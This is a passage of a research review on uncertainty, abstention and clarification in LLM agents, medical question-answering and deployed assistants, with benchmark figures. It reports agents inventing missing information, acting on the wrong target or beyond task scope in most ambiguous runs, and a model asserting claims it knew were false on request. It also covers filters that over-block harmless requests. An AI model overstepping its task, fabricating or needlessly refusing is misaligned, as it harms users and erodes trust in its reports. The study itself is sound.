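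The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded on 48.6% of tasks, and one based on GPT-5.5 succeeded on 41.8%. When GPT-5.5 had the user's answers in its prompt from the start, its success rate rose to 78.1%. Much of the difficulty was therefore in getting the information. On failed tasks, agents asked only 37% to 40% of the necessary questions, and more than half of the questions they asked were not among the expected ones. Some agents recognised that information was missing but made it up instead of asking.

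Agents can also ask too late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on 100 underspecified office tasks each, with a tool for asking questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through a task and Claude 50%. By then, an agent might already have taken an irreversible action.

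#### Acting regardless of the damage

A sensible agent would need more certainty before deleting a production database than before deleting a temporary file. Ji and colleagues tested whether agents behave this way, using 69 software operations tasks, each in 32 wordings. The wordings differed in how clearly they stated the action and its target, and in whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared one.

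Agents acted almost as often on shared systems, where an error could do more damage, as on contained ones (64.0% and 65.5% of runs). This resembles the earlier finding that models keep answering questions however high the stated penalty for an error. When agents acted, they changed the wrong object or did more than the task required in 56% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and its software. Actions were safe 67.9% of the time when the instruction identified a unique target, but only 8.6% of the time at the vaguest level, where several objects fitted the description.

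How often agents asked depended on both the model and its harness, the software that gives the model its context and runs its tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% to 45% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs in OpenAI's harness but 10.5% in the OpenCode harness. Ji and colleagues suspect that agents ask more when the harness offers a dedicated tool for asking.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found large differences between harnesses in 20,160 runs that combined five models with four harnesses. Agents asked in 26.6% of underspecified runs with the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three.

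Huang and colleagues' most worrying result concerns restrictions that the user forgot to mention, such as which files were off limits. Agents completed 77.5% of these tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but respected the restrictions in only 4.7% of runs, compared with 98.7% when the instructions stated them. The low figure is partly a result of the study's design, since no agent can reliably follow a rule it hasn't been told. But an instruction with a missing restriction can look complete, which gives the agent no reason to be uncertain. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the questions agents did ask would have raised compliance only to 9.4%.

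### Confidence scores over a whole run

In all these tests, the model itself decided when to stop or ask. A system could instead make it stop or ask when a confidence score falls below a threshold. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested how well each of several such scores separated successful runs from failed ones. The tests covered five models and four sets of tasks, including simulated customer service for an airline and a shop.

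To measure agreement, the researchers ran each task three more times and compared the actions or outcomes. They also asked the model to rate its own run, and combined token probabilities across steps. The best agreement score based on actions had an average AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.69 for self-ratings and 0.63 for token probabilities. These averages are too favorable because they use the best-performing score of each type for each model and task set.

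No type of score was reliable everywhere. With GPT-4o-mini, the token-based confidence of the least certain step had an AUROC of 0.72 on shop tasks but 0.24 on telecom tasks, where the agent tended to look more confident when it failed. Agreement on outcomes also did badly there, with an AUROC of 0.34. The model succeeded on only 11% of the telecom tasks, so most comparisons were between two failed runs. (With just 12 successes, these two telecom figures are imprecise.)

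Measuring agreement by running a task four times is harmless in a simulation, but with a real bank account it could mean making the same payment four times. A system could instead keep the run so far and sample only the next action several times. In one test on airline tasks, this method had an AUROC of at most 0.588. Bouchard and Chauhan computed their main scores only after the runs had ended, and they warn that using an untested score as a safety gate could create false assurance.

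### Handing uncertain steps to a larger model

In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) used an uncertainty score during the run. A small, cheap model proposes each action, and if the action's score exceeds a threshold, a larger model chooses the action instead. The best score was based on the perplexity of the proposed action. They set the threshold on 100 practice runs to limit how often the system would call the larger model.

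The main test was 400 runs of up to 50 steps in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Another 200 runs used MiniGrid, a small maze with a locked door. The table shows success rates with Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one.

| Set-up | ALFWorld | MiniGrid |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 68.3% | 85.5% |
| Random steps passed on | 77.0% | 93.0% |
| Uncertain steps passed on | 80.8% | 95.0% |
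| Large model alone | 78.3% | 99.0% |

On ALFWorld, the system matched the large model's performance while handing only about 15% of steps to it, at about a third of the cost. But handing over randomly chosen steps achieved 70% of the improvement. The remaining 3.8 points are within the margin of error for this pair of models, though choosing steps by uncertainty also did better than choosing them at random in the other combinations of models. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the large model some of the time, and a smaller part from choosing the right steps.

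The calls also tended to come late. On ALFWorld, the small model tended to become uncertain late in a run, after earlier mistakes had led it astray. A late handover can still save a search for a mug, but it can't reverse a payment the agent has already made. Agreement-based scores were also worse than token probabilities at recognising bad steps. Measured against labels from GPT-5.2, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.67 and mean token entropy had 0.71.

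Piatrashyn and colleagues measured success rather than harm, and the larger model always had to act. If both models misinterpret the instruction in the same way, handing the step to the larger model doesn't help. To protect against this, a system needs to send some steps to a person.

### The cost of needless stops

Each check during a run can also stop a task that was going well. If each step has an independent 2% chance of a needless stop, about 45% of 30-step tasks will be interrupted needlessly at least once ($1 - 0.98^{30}$). That share is 18% for 10-step tasks and 87% for 100-step tasks. Keeping it to at most 5% for 30-step tasks would require a rate per step of no more than about 0.17%, or one in 585.

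False alarms would interrupt fewer tasks if they clustered in the same ones. If each task set off the alarm either at every step or at none, a false-alarm rate of 2% per step would affect only 2% of tasks. The rate per step doesn't determine how many users the system will interrupt, so a developer should measure false alarms over whole tasks.

The acceptable rate of false alarms also depends on what happens after an alarm. In the ALFWorld test, a call to GPT-5.2 cost about 0.6 cents, so an unnecessary call wasted little money. Interrupting a person is more disruptive, and people may stop reading the requests. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. An agent can interrupt users less by asking only useful questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes a method that asks only when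 the answer should reduce uncertainty about the user's goal.

A system can also check only the actions that are hard to undo. If two of the 30 steps are irreversible and the false alarm rate is still 2%, needless stops affect about 4% of tasks instead of 45%. The system can require a person's approval for the most dangerous actions, however confident the model is. Ji and colleagues recommend keeping a person involved when agents change shared systems such as deployment and network traffic, where agents exceeded the scope of the task in 60% to 77% of runs. The developer has to identify the irreversible actions in advance, which is easier for a payment tool than for a command line that can delete almost anything.

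## Radiology and other medical tests

An answer key usually doesn't distinguish between wrong answers. In medicine, experts can label which wrong answers would harm a patient, so researchers can measure safety separately from accuracy. One question in a radiology test describes a newborn's chest X-ray, and the correct diagnosis is scimitar syndrome, a malformation of the lung veins. Two of the wrong options name conditions that need different treatment. The third names an overlapping condition that wouldn't by itself change the treatment, so choosing it is wrong but not dangerous.

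The question comes from RadSaFE-200, a set of 200 multiple-choice questions that Wind, Nguyen and colleagues built for *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026). Before they ran any model, a radiologist labeled each of the 865 answer options. A third are labeled high-risk, meaning that acting on them could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or serious mismanagement.

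The study tested 34 open-weight models, with 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, under six conditions. In one, the models received only the question and its options. In two others, they also received a short explanation by the radiologist, either alone or with a distracting sentence added. The last three conditions added material from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference: passages from a single search, a report compiled by a search agent, or as many passages as would fit in the model's input. The table gives percentages of all questions, averaged over the models. "Confident" means a confidence score of at least 0.80.

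| Condition | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Confident high-risk errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Radiologist's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Explanation with a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Search agent's report | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| Maximum context | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

The agent's report produced more correct answers than the single search, but it also produced more high-risk errors, and more of those errors were confident.

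### What a threshold would let through

The confidence score measures agreement between repeated answers. Most models answered each question 20 times at temperature 0.7, and three large ones answered three or five times. If $H$ is the entropy of the answers and $n$ the number of options, the score is

$$P = 1 - \frac{H}{\log(n+1)}$$

where the 1 in the denominator allows for invalid replies. On a four-option question, a split of 19 to 1 gives 0.88 and a split of 18 to 2 gives just under 0.80. A threshold of 0.80 is therefore strict, because it releases an answer only if at least 19 of the 20 samples agree.

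Even so, the threshold would miss most high-risk errors. When the models saw only the question, their mean confidence was 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors. High-risk errors made up 12.0% of responses and confident high-risk errors 8.0%, so about two thirds of high-risk errors would pass the threshold. This fraction is approximate because the 12.0% comes from single greedy answers and the 8.0% from majority votes. In a separate test of eight models, where both figures came from majority votes, they were 9.1% and 6.9%, so about three quarters would pass.

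A higher threshold would hardly help. At 0.95, all the samples have to agree, and confident high-risk errors still made up 7.5% of responses. Like the consistent errors on graduate science questions, these are repeated across samples, but a radiologist has judged them dangerous.

The threshold also withholds some correct answers, which raises the share of dangerous errors among the answers still given. If it left 80% of the questions answered, high-risk errors would make up 10% of the answers given, compared with 12% without a threshold. Sampling at temperature 1 would produce more disagreement and might expose a few more errors, but the threshold would probably then withhold more correct answers too.

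Proprietary models have this problem too. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* also computed confidence from agreement between samples and found it too high for OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini model, as well as for two DeepSeek models. Smaller models were even more overconfident.

### Voting over repeated answers

Wind and colleagues tested self-consistency on eight of the models under three conditions, again with up to 20 samples per question.

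| Condition | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, vote | High-risk errors, one answer | High-risk errors, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 79.3% | 80.0% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with a distracting sentence | 94.5% | 94.6% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Single search | 80.8% | 81.2% | 7.4% | 6.9% |

Voting changed every one of these averages by less than one percentage point, partly because of the study's design. The models were instructed to output only the letter of their answer, and those without a reasoning stage were limited to 10 tokens. Most of the models therefore could not write the chains of reasoning that the original method relied on, and a vote over single letters seldom differs from the greedy answer. The results are good evidence that voting over bare answers does little for safety, but weaker evidence about voting over answers reached through written reasoning.

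### Why the radiologist's explanation is an upper bound

The radiologist's explanation reduced high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%, far more than any other change in the study, but the radiologist wrote it knowing the correct answer. For a question about narrowed leg arteries, the correct option is that dual antiplatelet therapy is standard after stenting. The radiologist wrote that current guidelines recommend this, so the model only has to match the two statements. A hospital's system would have to find the relevant evidence without knowing the answer. The improvement is therefore an upper bound on what supplied evidence could achieve. The single search, which reduced high-risk errors only to 9.6%, is closer to what a real system can do.

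Evidence also didn't make the remaining errors easier to detect. With the explanation, mean confidence on high-risk errors was still 85.4%, compared with 98.5% on correct answers.

Supplied evidence can also lead different models to make the same error. The search agent wrote one report per question, and all 34 models received it. On one question about the chest, 18% of the models made a high-risk error after the single search. All of them did after reading the agent's report, so comparing their answers would have revealed no disagreement.

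### Three models voting

Wind and colleagues also formed four groups of three models and took a majority vote within each. On average, all three members chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions without added material and on 6.5% with the single search. The highest rate was 9.0%, for the group of Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Large-3 and DeepSeek-R1.

The groups outperformed the average model but generally not their best member. Without added material, the vote of the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek group was right on 85.5% of questions and made high-risk errors on 7.5%, compared with 88.4% and 5.5% for DeepSeek-R1 alone.

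A system could instead abstain unless all three models agree. Based on estimates from the published figures, a group of mid-sized models from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, without added material, would then answer roughly 76% to 84% of the questions and get 5% to 6% of those wrong, compared with 13.5% under a majority vote. For the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek group with the single search, the error rate would fall only from 13% to about 10%. These estimates cover all errors, not just high-risk ones, but they suggest that when models disagree, abstaining is more useful than taking the majority answer.

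Difficult questions limit both uses. When the models answered without added material, 15 of the 200 questions accounted for about 46% of all high-risk errors. On one of them, all 34 models were wrong and 33 chose a high-risk option. A developer who knew what kinds of questions these were could send them to a specialist regardless of the model's confidence.

### How reliable the harm labels are

A second radiologist, who had six years of experience but no board certification, labeled all the options without seeing the first radiologist's labels. The two agreed on whether an option was high-risk for only 59.8% of the options. The second radiologist labeled 69% of the options high-risk, compared with 33% for the first, and agreed with 269 of the first's 289 high-risk labels. The second radiologist's labels would therefore probably have given a much higher rate of high-risk errors.

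The comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the rates, because the same labels apply to all six conditions. But the questions were text only and already described the findings, so the study did not test whether a model can read an image.

### Consistency between answering and judging

Some systems have a model check its own work, which makes sense only if the model applies the same standard when it writes as when it judges. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured this consistency for ten models and 491 concepts. In each of 12 tests, a model tries to produce something with a particular property, then judges in a second call whether the output has it. For example, it edits a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the correct answer, and then tries to solve the edited question. This kind of consistency differs from agreement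 between samples, since a model could give the same answer 20 times and reject it on every review.

They then compared consistency with medical mistakes from *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues, 2025). That project extracted mistakes from simulated conversations between an AI doctor and an AI patient and turned them into 3,390 questions, and medical experts validated 211 of them. In one case, a patient's seizures had increased from once a month to once or twice a week. The model advised contacting a neurologist "today or tomorrow", although the patient needed to speak to one the same day or go to an emergency department.

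More consistent models reproduced more of these mistakes. On a consistency scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a score 0.1 higher was associated with about 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake, after controlling for accuracy on medical exam questions.

The total of 491 concepts makes this evidence look stronger than it is. The medical comparison used only 49 concepts, and the relationship appeared only when models were compared with each other. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on it (p = 0.66). The relevant sample size is therefore the number of models, which was apparently nine because Mancoridis and Hitzig dropped Gemini 3 Pro from this part. Four of the nine came from OpenAI.

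With nine independent models, a simple correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Even an observed correlation of 0.7 would be compatible with true values from about 0.07 to 0.93. Models from the same company are not fully independent, which widens the range further. The paper's regression gave a p-value of 0.036, but this method tends to understate uncertainty with so few models. Leaving out one of the 12 tests raised the p-value to 0.236.

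A tendency to approve could also explain the result. A model that approves whatever it is shown would look consistent on most of the tests and might overlook missing safety advice. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they could not fully separate this tendency from consistency. Their result is a reason not to choose a medical model for its consistency alone, but it doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes.

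### Medical tests of abstention

The radiology study did not let the models abstain, but *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) tested abstention on medical questions. Without worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3-14B answered 47.8% of the questions correctly when it had to answer and 37.2% when it could abstain, which it did 22.2% of the time. If the second figure counts abstentions as incorrect, the model was right on 47.9% of the questions it chose to answer, about what it would have scored by abstaining at random. The 4-billion-parameter version improved slightly, from 50.0% when it had to answer to about 52.1% on the questions it chose to answer.

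*Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge* likewise found no significant link between accuracy and abstention across medical disciplines.

Abstention worked better in *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*. The system was a version of LLaVA-Med, a medical model that reads images, further trained to classify brain scans. It was right on 966 of 1,000 test images. A rule withheld a prediction if any of several warning conditions applied. It withheld 18 predictions, of which 12 were wrong, and the error rate among the rest fell from 3.40% to 2.24%. Withholding 18 predictions at random would have caught fewer than one error on average, so the rule clearly picked out doubtful cases. But with only 34 errors, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

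The two systems' difference in design probably matters more than their difference in subject. The scan classifier was trained for one narrow task with a fixed set of answers, and a rule outside the model determined which answers to withhold. Qwen3-14B was a general model answering varied questions, and the model itself had to determine when to abstain. But even the scan system released 22 of its 34 errors, or 65%, which is close to the two thirds of high-risk errors that would pass the radiology threshold. The study also counted all errors equally, so the 12 that the system withheld may not have been the most dangerous.

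Withholding an answer can also harm a patient if it delays treatment. RadSaFE-200 doesn't capture this, because it counts an invalid reply as a wrong answer but never as a high-risk one, so a system that answered nothing would have no high-risk errors. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) includes harm from inaction. In this benchmark, 29 physicians judged the benefit or harm of individual actions in 100 clinical cases and 1,000 variants of them, and the results include a "do nothing" option for comparison. A developer could use such labels to set a threshold that weighs the harm of a wrong recommendation against the harm of giving none.

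The harm from abstaining also depends on who takes over the case. *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults* describes a system in which GPT-4o recommends which drugs a patient could stop taking and passes the cases it is unsure about to an expert. Abstaining does little harm if the expert reviews those cases promptly, but a patient using a chatbot alone at night may get no advice.

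Multiple-choice tests cannot measure what happens to patients. A high-risk label is a radiologist's judgment of what could happen if someone acted on the answer, but a doctor might reject the answer or a later scan might correct it. The effect on patients also depends on how clinicians react when a system indicates uncertainty, which these tests don't measure either.

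## Deployed assistants and the people who use them

Accuracy alone doesn't show how often a released assistant misleads its users, because the questions it doesn't get right include both wrong answers and abstentions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that separates the two. The paper comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates models independently of their developers.

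### Correct, wrong and withheld answers

The test asks factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software engineering, which a model has to answer from memory. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining counts as zero. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly. If $N$ is the net score and $H$ the hallucination rate, both written as fractions, the share of correct answers is

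$$c = \frac{N+H}{1+H}$$

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gave Google's Gemini 4 Carbon a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which means it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it answered 22% of the questions incorrectly.

The same calculation works for older models. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in the original paper (4.8), and Artificial Analysis (2025) put its hallucination rate at 48%. In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis reported accuracies of 57% for GPT-5.5 and 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their hallucination rates, 86% and 50%, come second-hand from the Substack newsletter karozieminski.

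| Model | Test version | Correct | Wrong | Withheld or partial | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 55% | 22–23% | 22–23% | 29% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |

These measurements are independent, but the published figures are rounded, so the shares could be off by about a point. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers* reports that Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2.

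Per 1,000 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 20 fewer correct answers than GPT-5.5 but about 145 fewer wrong ones, because it abstained far more often. A ranking by accuracy would still put GPT-5.5 first.

Carbon and Fable 5.1 differ more in accuracy, so the choice between them depends on how much harm an error does. Per 1,000 questions, Fable gives about 94 more correct answers and 175 more wrong ones. It is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about 54% as much harm as a correct one does good. The net score weighs correct and wrong answers equally, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. With a penalty of 9 points per error, which corresponds to a threshold of 90%, Fable would average −1.30 points per question and Carbon +0.18. A user who needs 90% confidence would therefore do better with no answers at all than with all of Fable's.

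Abstention has also become more selective. Carbon withheld answers about as often as Claude 4.1 Opus had a year earlier, but its share of wrong answers was 5% instead of 31%. Version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the comparison probably understates the progress.

A low hallucination rate alone is not a good reason to choose a model, because a model that knows almost nothing can achieve one by answering almost nothing. On the first version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the lowest rate belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that declined to answer 99% of the questions it didn't get right. On version 1.1, the lowest rate was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, the predecessor of Gemini 4 Carbon. Argon's net score was not among the top three, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly and declined to answer about half or more. Tom's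 Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) describes Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate, but Carbon has the highest net score, not the lowest hallucination rate.

### What developers report about their own models

The figures in the next table are self-reported. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's results, gives shares for Claude Mythos Preview on 100Q-Hard, Anthropic's internal set of difficult factual questions. The shares for Gemini 2.5 Pro have to be calculated from two Google publications.

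| Model | Test | Correct | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100Q-Hard | 60.1% | 27.0% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | SimpleQA Verified | 54.5% | about 41.5% | about 4% |

The two models took different tests, so the table doesn't establish which of them abstains more readily.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 score of 55.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1,000 questions. This score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on all questions and its accuracy on the questions it attempted. If $c$ is the share of correct answers and $a$ is the share of questions attempted, the score equals $2c/(1+a)$. Google DeepMind (2025) gives the model's accuracy on all questions as 54.5%. If both figures come from the same run, the model attempted 96% of the questions. Google DeepMind also reports an accuracy of 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The other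 27.9% could be any mix of wrong answers and unattempted questions.

According to Anews' *US tech giant Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), Google says that Carbon makes about half as many unsupported claims as Argon in internal tests. Google does not report the absolute rates. On AA-Omniscience, however, Carbon's hallucination rate was nearly three times Argon's. Both results can be correct, because an unsupported claim in a long piece of work is different from a wrong answer to a short factual question.

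Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, the card for a smaller model, mentions hallucinations as a general limitation. When Mashable asked about the lack of hallucination data in Gemini's system cards, a Google spokesperson said that improving factuality was an ongoing scientific effort.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share weights, reports a net score of 57 for Mythos on the public part of AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis measured 43 for Fable on the first version of the test. Fable has stricter safeguards and passes some requests to less capable models, which may explain part of the gap. Easier public questions are a less likely explanation, because scores on the public and private questions of version 1.1 differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models.

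#### Errors that users noticed

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures errors on ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual mistakes. It reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the flagged mistakes. The Next Web (2026) reports that Astra's hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2%. Neither of the card's measures distinguishes a correct answer from an abstention, so the improvement could come from better knowledge, more caution or both.

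The way OpenAI collected the conversations could also favor the new model. If an old and a new model each make errors in 10% of conversations, independently of each other, then the new model will err in only 10% of the conversations where the old model did, although it is no better overall. OpenAI warns that the error rates on this set do not represent ordinary use. Users also can't flag errors they don't notice, so convincing mistakes are probably underrepresented.

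### Safeguards in the products

The safeguards Anthropic and OpenAI describe for these models mostly respond to the subject of a request or the type of action. In Fable 5.1, classifiers for areas such as cybersecurity and biology can end the conversation or hand it to a less capable model, which is refusal rather than abstention.

OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy that lists when the model must pause and ask the user, such as before some purchases. In tests on simulated office tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions, the policy reduced the rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra, which was already more careful. These rates cover harmful outcomes but not unnecessary interruptions. In OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, a second model also reviews certain commands and can block them.

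As described, none of these safeguards compares several sampled answers or withholds an answer because the model's confidence is below a threshold. Outside tests can't establish whether a developer also uses such checks, because a tester can't distinguish an "I don't know" written by the model from one that software displays in place of a withheld answer. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience asks each question only once, so its results don't measure how often a model gives the same answer when asked again.

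### The cost of repeated sampling

Price is one practical obstacle to repeated sampling in a product. Anews gives Carbon's introductory price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, with a 95% discount on input stored from an earlier call. If a question takes 1,000 input tokens and the model writes 2,000 tokens, including its reasoning, one answer costs 2.2 cents. Ten answers cost 20.3 cents, even if the discount applies to nine of the ten prompts, because most of the cost is output. For a million questions, the bill rises from $22,000 to about $203,000, not counting the cost of checking whether the answers mean the same thing. Both amounts double at the standard price.

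Long tasks cost more. Tom's Hardware reports that Fable 5.1 costs an average of $12.99 per task on Artificial Analysis' main set of tests. Running such a task four times, as Bouchard and Chauhan did to measure agreement between agents' runs, would cost about $52.

Sampling ten answers one after another takes ten times as long, on average, as sampling one. Sampling them in parallel avoids most of this delay, but the system still has to wait for the slowest answer. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of taking more than 30 seconds, the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 65%.

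### How people respond to expressed doubt

A system can also show an uncertain answer with a warning instead of withholding it. Whether this helps depends on how readers respond to the warning. In a preregistered 2024 experiment, Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 participants answer medical questions. Some participants had help from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When its answers expressed doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The first-person warnings reduced reliance on wrong answers but did not eliminate it.

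The experiment compared groups that saw different wording, so it is good evidence that the wording changed people's behavior. It is weaker evidence about an assistant people use every day, because users may learn to ignore a phrase they see often.

The benefit also depends on which answers get a warning. Suppose users accept 80% of answers without a warning and 60% with one, whether the answer is right or wrong. If a system adds warnings to 100 answers of which 70 are wrong, users accept 14 fewer wrong answers and 6 fewer correct ones. If only 30 are wrong, users accept 6 fewer wrong answers and 14 fewer correct ones. Users who can check an answer may still benefit in the second case, but those who discard it lose more correct answers than wrong ones. Errors that the model makes with high confidence would get no warning.

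### When nobody takes over the question

Abstaining protects a user only if the question then goes to someone who can handle it. A person alone with a chatbot has to find another source, which may be worse.

Per 1,000 questions, Carbon gave about 46 wrong answers and withheld about 369, while Fable 5.1 gave 220 wrong answers. Suppose that users take some of the withheld questions to a more confident system, which answers all of them and is wrong 60% of the time. If users took about 290 of the 369 questions there, they would end up with as many wrong answers as with Fable. If they took half, they would end up with about 157, still fewer than with Fable. This calculation is hypothetical and does not measure how many users switch.

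Users might also rephrase a question until the assistant answers. If each new wording has an independent 20% chance of getting an answer, about 67% of users who try five wordings will get at least one. That answer may be a guess, and it might not mention the earlier abstentions. Testers who ask each question only once would count the first abstention as a success.

Instructions can also lead an assistant to make false claims. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 asserted claims it recognised as false, such as that the moon landing was faked, more readily than other recent Claude models when a system prompt asked for them and the model judged them to be low-harm. A good abstention rate on plain questions therefore doesn't guarantee the same caution when a user, or a company that builds on the model, pushes for a particular answer.

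#### Correct answers that users never see

Abstaining too often deprives users of useful answers, even if they don't go elsewhere. According to Anthropic's card, Mythos 5.1 abstained less than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on AA-Omniscience and gave more correct and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. If the two models knew about the same amount, roughly half of the additional answers were right, and many of the answers Mythos 5 withheld would have been useful to someone able to check them. Making the model guess after each abstention, as Zong and colleagues did, would measure more directly how many withheld answers are right.

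Filters for harmful requests can also withhold useful answers. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers still block some harmless requests out of caution, though fewer than Fable 5's did at launch. Google claims that Carbon oversteps its task 26% less often than before and does too little 29% less often in multistep work. If the model had only become more cautious, it would probably overstep less but do too little more often, so a fall in both would suggest better judgment. But without the original rates, these percentages don't show how many users either problem affects.

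Usage records can show that people leave or rephrase their question after an abstention, but not that the abstention caused it. Difficult questions lead to more abstentions, and people may rephrase difficult questions anyway. Similarly, complaints could fall after an update because the assistant improved, dissatisfied users left or people began to ask easier questions. A developer could separate these explanations by randomly assigning users to a stricter or a looser threshold and comparing how many obtain a correct answer, accept a wrong one or give up.
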